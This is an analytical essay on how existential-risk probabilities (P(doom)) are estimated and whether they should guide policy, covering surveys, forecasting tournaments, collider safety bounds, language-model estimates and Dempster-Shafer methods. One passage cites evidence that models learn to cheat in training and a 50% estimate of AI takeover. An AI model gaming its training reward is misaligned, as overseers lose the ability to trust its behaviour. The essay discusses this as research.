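The simplest form of expert elicitation is asking one person for a number. Economists have used two such estimates, from Martin Rees and Nicholas Stern, to calculate expected loss. Beard and colleagues classify both as opinions without clear reasoning. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having had any.

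Surveys average many people's opinions, which removes individual errors as long as people do not share them. But averaging can also mislead. Suppose three experts give the following estimates.

| Expert | Chance of superintelligence | Chance it causes extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

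Multiplying the median answers to the two separate questions gives 25%, but the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction is 9%. A survey can therefore produce either number from the same opinions, depending on its questions.

Other methods try to give more weight to better judges or to improve everyone's judgement. Researchers can test experts on questions with known answers, but not on extinctions. In the Delphi technique, experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The researcher David Manheim questioned specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea at first, so he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. They then reached a reasonable degree of consensus, and only one still called it impossible.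 The questioning produced usable numbers, but it could also have made the scenario feel more likely than it is.

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money or points, which works badly for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect. The forecasting site Metaculus asks users to answer its extinction question "in good faith".

### The trade-off between ease and quality

Beard and colleagues rated each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness for policy and how easily a small research group could apply it.

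| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
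| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Weighted surveys | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are informal judgements, but they show that the methods that give better results are generally harder to use, as Baum (2020) points out in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to the review. Beard and colleagues accept this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), though they think researchers could easily do better on both counts. Stating one's assumptions and uncertainty, for example, takes little effort.

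Baum's more important point concerns what the probability refers to. He splits it into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that its consequences reach the chosen threshold, such as the collapse of civilization or human extinction. Ord puts the probability of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5% and the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by one at 0.1%, which implies a P₂ of about 2%. Records of past crises and false alarms are evidence about P₁, but not about whether survivors could grow food and rebuild, which P₂ depends on. A well-researched P₁ can therefore make the final estimate look much more reliable than it is.

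Baum adds that people making decisions only sometimes need a probability, which anticipates a wider dispute over whether to use such numbers at all.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists sometimes calculate that an experiment has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes that the physicists' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not, then

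P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose a report gives a risk of 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 10⁻⁴ chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so improving the original calculation would barely change it. Even if the report had found the catastrophe impossible, the reader's estimate would still be one in ten million.

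A 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors in hospital drug doses, which can be fatal, occur at a rate of about 1% to 2%. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a model error. Its designers understood the relevant theory but left out an important reaction, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

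The weak point is P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. They use 10⁻³ in their own example, which gives a total of one in a million. With 10⁻⁶, the total would be only two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument only returns us to what we would have believed without the argument. We would already be extremely confident that dropping a pencil is safe, but less confident about an experiment that creates conditions nobody has studied.

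Several independent arguments can justify a lower probability estimate than any one of them alone. If two arguments each have a 10⁻³ chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁶. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took a similar approach to black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and that if any were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

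The correction matters much less for the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe. An estimate of 10% already leaves plenty of room for error, and a small chance of a flaw in the reasoning could move it in either direction. The correction would matter again for a claim that catastrophe is virtually certain, because any noticeable change from doubting an argument for 99.9999% would be downward.

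### Collider safety bounds

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into matter like itself. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz reasoned that cosmic rays produce similar collisions throughout space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would destroy stars more often than astronomers observe. The physicists concluded that the collider had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the Earth in ten years of operation.

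In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

Kent doubted that anyone would have authorized an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that a risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. Another team's most cautious bound, calculated from the survival of the Moon, was 10⁻⁵, which allowed 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of its paper, the team had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

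The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not a forecast. Kent stresses that the evidence is consistent with no risk, which is also what current theory predicts. The size of the bound depends partly on assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave, and he warns that natural equivalents of the experiment may have been too rare to give a strong enough bound. He objects to offering the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself. To judge whether it is sufficient, he argues, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the true risk equaled the bound.

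Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste that aims to keep the annual risk of events that might kill around five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth would require an annual risk well below 10⁻¹⁵, and counting 10¹⁷ future lives would lower the limit to 10⁻²². Deriving such a small bound from astronomical records requires theoretical assumptions, so Ord and colleagues' correction would apply.

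The strangelet calculation needed around 30 steps. If each had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being calculated. The wider case for the collider's safety did have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because no one could have observed its destruction. Their corrected bound on the risk was less than 10⁻¹² a year, so the collider was apparently even safer than the physicists had claimed.

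### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they took part in a four-stage process that rewarded them for making accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

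The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. The specialists were not a representative sample, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out.

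The institute separately found that the wording of a question could change the answer. Members of the public estimated the chance of extinction to be about a million times lower when asked for odds (1 in some number) instead of a percentage. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, and the tournament did not test for it.

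By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

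The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending current trends. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

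The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Even a strong correlation would have been only indirect evidence about extinction risk. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and forecasters could score well on these by expecting little change, whereas an existential catastrophe would break from every trend. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead.

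Waiting will not settle the matter either, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity dies out, and survival is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. Suppose we initially consider the specialists' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% equally likely to be the true probability of extinction by 2100. If the hazard is constant, surviving until mid-2025 raises our confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to about 50.05%. Surviving to 2100 raises it only to about 51.3%, because both figures imply that survival is likely.

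The errors about AI still give people who expected slow progress a reason to shorten their timelines, and they weaken forecasts of low risk that depended on slow progress. But the 38 results are mainly evidence about how quickly AI improves, which is a separate question from how dangerous it becomes.

### Asking language models

On 6 November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question came from a survey of AI researchers, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers.

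| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The question sets no date, so it is ambiguous in the same way as any undated P(doom). A model's answer of 10% might be the probability by 2100 or over all time, and the narrow range of answers does not show that they all refer to the same period.

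Agreement is evidence of accuracy when people reach the same answer independently. Language models learn from overlapping text, which may include the survey Kauk used, and developers train them further in similar ways. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by this later training.

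A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors would require knowing the true risk. Adding another thousand models trained on the same material would make the average more stable without bringing it much closer to the truth.

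Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate but raised the upper end of its range. More capable models might be using some information about their own abilities, as Kauk suggests, or they might be better at reproducing what AI researchers write. Estimates from newer models were also closer together, which could equally result from more similar training. Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published forecasts out of the training data. This would show how much the models are reproducing those forecasts, though an estimate that stayed at 10% could still be wrong.

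## The dispute over whether these probabilities should guide decisions

Governments often act on rough estimates, so a probability does not have to be accurate to be useful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too poor to use even as rough guides and mislead policymakers. They republished the essay in 2026, when P(doom) had become a common subject of public debate, and judged the newer estimates no more rigorous.

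### Data, theory and personal judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster can support a probability with past data, a theory or personal judgement. To use data, the forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one being forecast. An insurer can use earlier accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that caused mass deaths as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

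A good theory can make up for missing data. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception because an impact is a purely physical event, so physics supports extrapolating from small impacts to large ones.

The fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere is another exception. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that physicists took it up in 1942, before anyone had set off such an explosion. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. A forecaster can therefore have good grounds for a probability without any precedent. AI researchers, however, have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

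The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might engage in.

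We might still trust an unexplained judgement if the forecaster had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecast different events. The more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of systematic exaggeration.

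This conclusion is too strong. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all the forecasts are useless for the comparison. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so 300 forecasts would be enough to raise serious doubts about that figure. The main obstacle is again the reference class problem, since nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI.

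Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they believe the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

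Their conclusion about policy depends on that belief, which is a political premise. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, it would owe an explanation to the people and companies who lose from the ban, and citing a probability that nobody can justify would not be enough.

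Permitting a dangerous activity also imposes a risk on people who object to it, which is a problem for this principle. The philosopher Carissa Véliz shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about forecasts, but she observes in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. If reasonable people can reject the belief that AI will kill everyone, they can also reject the opposite belief.

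Narayanan and Kapoor value forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, accept that companies may find forecasts of existential risk helpful, and see nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it.

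### Numbers and words

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who avoid numbers usually use vague words instead. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer described an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave percentages for phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely", and their answers differed widely. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction at least makes clear that they do not mean 1% or 50%.

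People interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

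Numbers also let other people check a forecast and see when it changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022. The invasion came 13 days later. No one will be able to check a forecast of extinction in this way, but stating one does limit how the forecaster can respond to new evidence. If X is extinction and E is an earlier event, then

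P(X|E) ≤ P(X)/P(E)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic can consistently raise the estimate of extinction to at most one in 10,000. A worried forecaster who started at 10% and gave the attack an 80% chance can raise the estimate to at most 12.5%. A sceptic who jumped to 5% would have to admit that the original figures were wrong.

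The attack would also be strong evidence that the worried forecaster understands cyberattacks better. It would be evidence that they understand extinction better only to the extent that the two questions are connected. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their beliefs about long-term risk.

### Whether every decision implies a probability

A government that refuses to use a probability must still decide what to do, and its decision may imply one. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a share f of a risk p, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. On average, the policy is worth its cost if

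p > C/(fL)

The table applies this to three hypothetical policies. It counts only the lives of 330 million Americans, at Shulman and Thornley's cautious value of $7 million each, which makes L about $2,300 trillion.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth its cost if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.04% |
| Testing and licensing | $500 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
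| Long halt to AI development | $50 trillion | 50% | 4.3% |

If officials accept these costs and effects but reject the research, they are acting as though the risk were below 0.04%, even if they say it is unknowable. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this kind of argument a formal basis in 1954 by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

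In practice, a decision reveals much less than a specific probability. Rejecting the research implies only an upper limit on the probability, and the officials might have rejected it because they doubted that it would work. Some choices do not fit any probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they give black a probability below one third. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they give black a probability above one third. They prefer known odds in both cases. These choices are inconsistent under Savage's theory, but they are not obviously unreasonable.

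An official who has a probability in mind need not publish it. Publishing it would help others notice if one department rejected the cheap research while another demanded the halt, since the two positions imply incompatible risks on the table's figures. But newspapers might repeat the figure without the reasons behind it. An official could instead publish the threshold and say that the research is worthwhile unless the risk is below 0.04%. Critics could then argue about the threshold without anyone claiming to know the risk.

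### When a wide range is enough

Even a very uncertain estimate can settle a decision if its whole range falls on one side of a policy's threshold. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers' estimates of extinction or extreme disempowerment ran from 1% to 25%. If the table's figures were right, everyone in that range would favour both the research and the licensing, but they would disagree about the halt, because its threshold of 4.3% lies inside the range. A commenter on the article argues that chances of 2% and 17% call for very similar responses. On the table's figures, that is true of the research and the licensing, but a 17% chance would justify the halt and a 2% chance would not.

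*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* also relies on a threshold. It holds that urgent investigation and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we cannot be confident humanity would survive. The 1% is the chance of developing such technology, not of dying from it, so a person could accept the argument while giving extinction a much lower probability. It is a good argument for research and monitoring, but it deliberately leaves open which precautions to take, and people disagree about the expensive ones.

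The share of the risk that a policy would remove is often as uncertain as the risk itself, and the policy could even increase the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the danger, a higher P(doom) strengthens the case against a halt. Two people who agree on a 10% risk could therefore disagree about whether to halt AI development.

P(doom) may also be the wrong probability to compare with a threshold. The p in the formula is the risk without the policy, whereas a forecaster's figure usually allows for likely government action. Someone might give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, and if a government took that figure as a reason not to regulate, the figure would then be too low. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with climate change, where analysts can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions.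 AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives a roulette wheel as an example of risk, and describes uncertainty as a situation people understand too poorly to put a number on, even in principle. It classifies extinction by AI as uncertainty.

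Knight's "risk" is narrower than the concept (C, U), so extinction by AI can be a risk in the broader sense and still be a case of Knightian uncertainty. In that case, an analyst could not calculate an expected loss or use it to compare AI with other dangers. This would not show that the danger is small, because a confident claim that AI is safe would also require calculable odds, as would a confident claim that it is deadly.

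Bayesians reject Knight's distinction, arguing that a person can always express a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick's lottery, with its numbered coupons, is one way to express it. Cosmos Institute replies that this makes uncertainty look like a calculable risk without providing the feedback that makes calculated risks trustworthy. Epidemiologists had such feedback when they estimated the death rate from COVID-19, because hospital data could prove them wrong.

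Both sides have a point because they address different parts of a risk description. The lottery produces a value for Q, the measure of uncertainty, while the feedback that Cosmos Institute wants would strengthen K, the background knowledge.

Existential risks also do not all fall on the same side of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Asteroid impacts are close to Knight's risk, while nuclear war lies between the two. Nobody could calculate the odds of igniting the atmosphere until physicists worked out the physics involved. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, which fits these cases better than Knight's sharp division.

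Cosmos Institute suggests acting without a probability estimate, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, easily reversed measures, and require visible progress before spending more. This is sensible advice for getting started, but it does not determine how to divide a budget between AI and pandemics. Cosmos Institute also suggests setting thresholds for observable harms, which would fail if the first serious harm were extinction. More formal methods, such as Belief and Plausibility, also avoid relying on one probability. Belief and Plausibility uses one number for how far the evidence supports a claim and another for how far it fails to rule the claim out.

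### The 10% exchange of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded on X the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he later described the risk from current models as low.

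His statement is better than most P(doom) figures because it names an event, the death of all humans, which is clearer than "doom" or "catastrophe", and gives a ten-year event window. But the probability has only a lower limit, so 11% and 90% would both fit. He gave no method. He mentioned one piece of background knowledge, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, but did not explain how this leads to 10% rather than 1% or 50%. He also did not say whether he assumed that governments would intervene.

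Journalists quickly changed details that Coxon had supplied. The Irish Times and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) both gave the deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had warned about the end of the decade. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is only about a 4% chance by the summer of 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) added "without proper safeguards", a condition not in the post.

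Such a condition can make an estimate more useful if the forecaster intends it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He supports this with evidence that models learn to cheat in training. His figure does not confirm Hubinger's, because a takeover is a different event from extinction, and getting from the evidence to 50% still requires judgement. But policymakers can see from the condition which future the estimate applies to, and can infer that they could choose another.

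Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, defended Hubinger's figure of 10% in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, calling it "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, and that it is very foolish to assume the risk is as low as 1%. These statements are compatible only if he knows enough to doubt 1% but not enough to choose between, say, 5% and 30%. He has offered little evidence that the risk is above 1%, beyond the fact that humanity has never created anything smarter than itself.

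Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that a prediction is not scientific just because a scientist makes it. Hinton would partly agree, since he described his own range of 10% to 20% for catastrophic harm as a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. But Huang had himself put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%. That is also a probability, and claiming that something is impossible requires stronger evidence than giving it a 10% chance.

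Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, an accurate P(doom) would not show which safeguard to build. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. Policymakers need that analysis with or without a probability, although they may need some idea of the probability to decide how much of it to fund.

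The mathematician Timothy Gowers responded to the same uncertainty by joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He is too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The calculation requires no estimate of P(doom) beyond the assumption that the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with, but it depends on how much mathematicians can reduce that risk, and nobody has good evidence for that either.

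### Existence, estimation and policy

Critics of P(doom) often combine the claims that the probability does not exist, that nobody can estimate it well, and that it should not guide public policy. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

Whether extinction by AI has a probability depends on the definition. Kaplan and Garrick use the word for a degree of belief, so a person can assign a probability to extinction even though it has no frequency. Cosmos Institute takes this to mean that P(doom) describes the speaker rather than the world, and objects that no outcome would show an estimate of 30% to be wrong. That is also true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but we can judge weather forecasters because they make hundreds of similar predictions. The objection is therefore about whether anyone can test an estimate of extinction, and it doesn't show that there is no probability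 to estimate.

There is much more agreement that nobody can estimate the probability well. Véliz concludes from the spread of predictions that "we are clueless". The Irish Times illustrates the spread with one group's figure of 30.5% and another's of 0.38%, but the first was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the second was for extinction by the end of this century. The difference in questions explains part of that gap, but not the gap in the tournament, where everyone answered the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor regard their objection as an empirical one that better evidence could in theory overcome, though they do not expect this soon.

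Hinton agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, but he wants AI development to slow down. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he explains that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. A passenger who refuses to board gives up little and doesn't stop anyone else from riding. Slowing AI down would sacrifice some of its benefits and force the decision on people who think AI is safe, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a justification that those people could accept.

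Better evidence would help provide that justification, but it would not end the argument about policy. If scientists established that AI had exactly a 1% chance of causing extinction, citizens could still disagree about how much income or freedom to give up to avoid it.

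## Frameworks that do not rest on a single probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it, and Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. Some proposed alternatives use two or more numbers or attach a rating to a single probability, while others start with scenarios or with the weaknesses of societies. Most of these proposals address the problem of an unknown probability but leave the analyst to choose a time limit and a way to measure the loss.

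### Belief and Plausibility

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a system with three components, one of which has caused a failure. An expert gives component A a 30% chance of being responsible but knows nothing about B and C. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst assign the remaining 70% to "B or C" without dividing it. An analyst who had to give each component its own probability might assign 35% each to B and C, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge supports.

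In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) applies this theory to AI. He introduces the theory with a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and we know nothing about the other three. There are then three reasonable answers to the question of how likely we are to roll a star.

| Measure | Calculation | Answer |
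|---|---|---|
| Belief: how far the evidence supports a star | 1 known star out of 6 sides | 17% |
| Plausibility: how far the evidence fails to rule out a star | 1 known star and 3 unseen sides out of 6 | 67% |
| Probability, judging by the sides we have seen | 1 star out of 3 seen sides | 33% |

The gap between 17% and 67% comes entirely from not knowing what is on the unseen sides. If we looked at them and found no stars, Belief and Plausibility would both be 17%. If we found three stars, both would be 67%. The roll would still be random, but we would know the odds. Lohn argues that for existential risk from AI, epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) is far greater than uncertainty from chance.

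He records an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability from the first two numbers alone:

p = C/(C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives a probability of one third. Lohn then shows that very different triplets could produce the 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that the concerned group gave in Rosenberg and colleagues' project.

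| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is mostly against a catastrophe. An expert with the second has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker might respond to the first by preparing for a known danger and to the second by paying for research.

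The two probabilities match only because the formula leaves out ignorance. If the analyst instead divides ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the first expert's probability is still 25% but the second's is 49.9%. The formula also converts the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], which represents no evidence against a catastrophe, into a probability of 100%. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may mean this triplet, which has a Belief of 25% and a Plausibility of 100%. Asking experts for the triplet is therefore safer than working backwards from their probabilities. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

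The answers could show where a disagreement lies. The sceptics in the same project gave a probability of 0.1%, 250 times lower than the concerned group's. Lohn points out that both groups could still have had a Belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. He doubts this, because the concerned group had positive arguments for expecting extinction, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

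High Plausibility is weak grounds for action by itself. A newly invented danger, with no evidence for or against it, has a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate more aggressive policy. But the claim that an aggressive policy would backfire might be just as plausible.

Belief and Plausibility also do not solve the other two problems. The question "How strong is the evidence that AI will cause extinction?" has no time limit unless the person asking adds one. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, multiplying that number by the second expert's Belief gives 8 million expected deaths, and multiplying it by the Plausibility gives nearly 8 billion. If the loss is infinite, both products are infinite.

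### Combining experts who disagree

In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right. The remaining 20% is ignorance. When an expert gives a 15% chance of catastrophe, it is less obvious whether the remaining 85% is ignorance or evidence that catastrophe won't happen.

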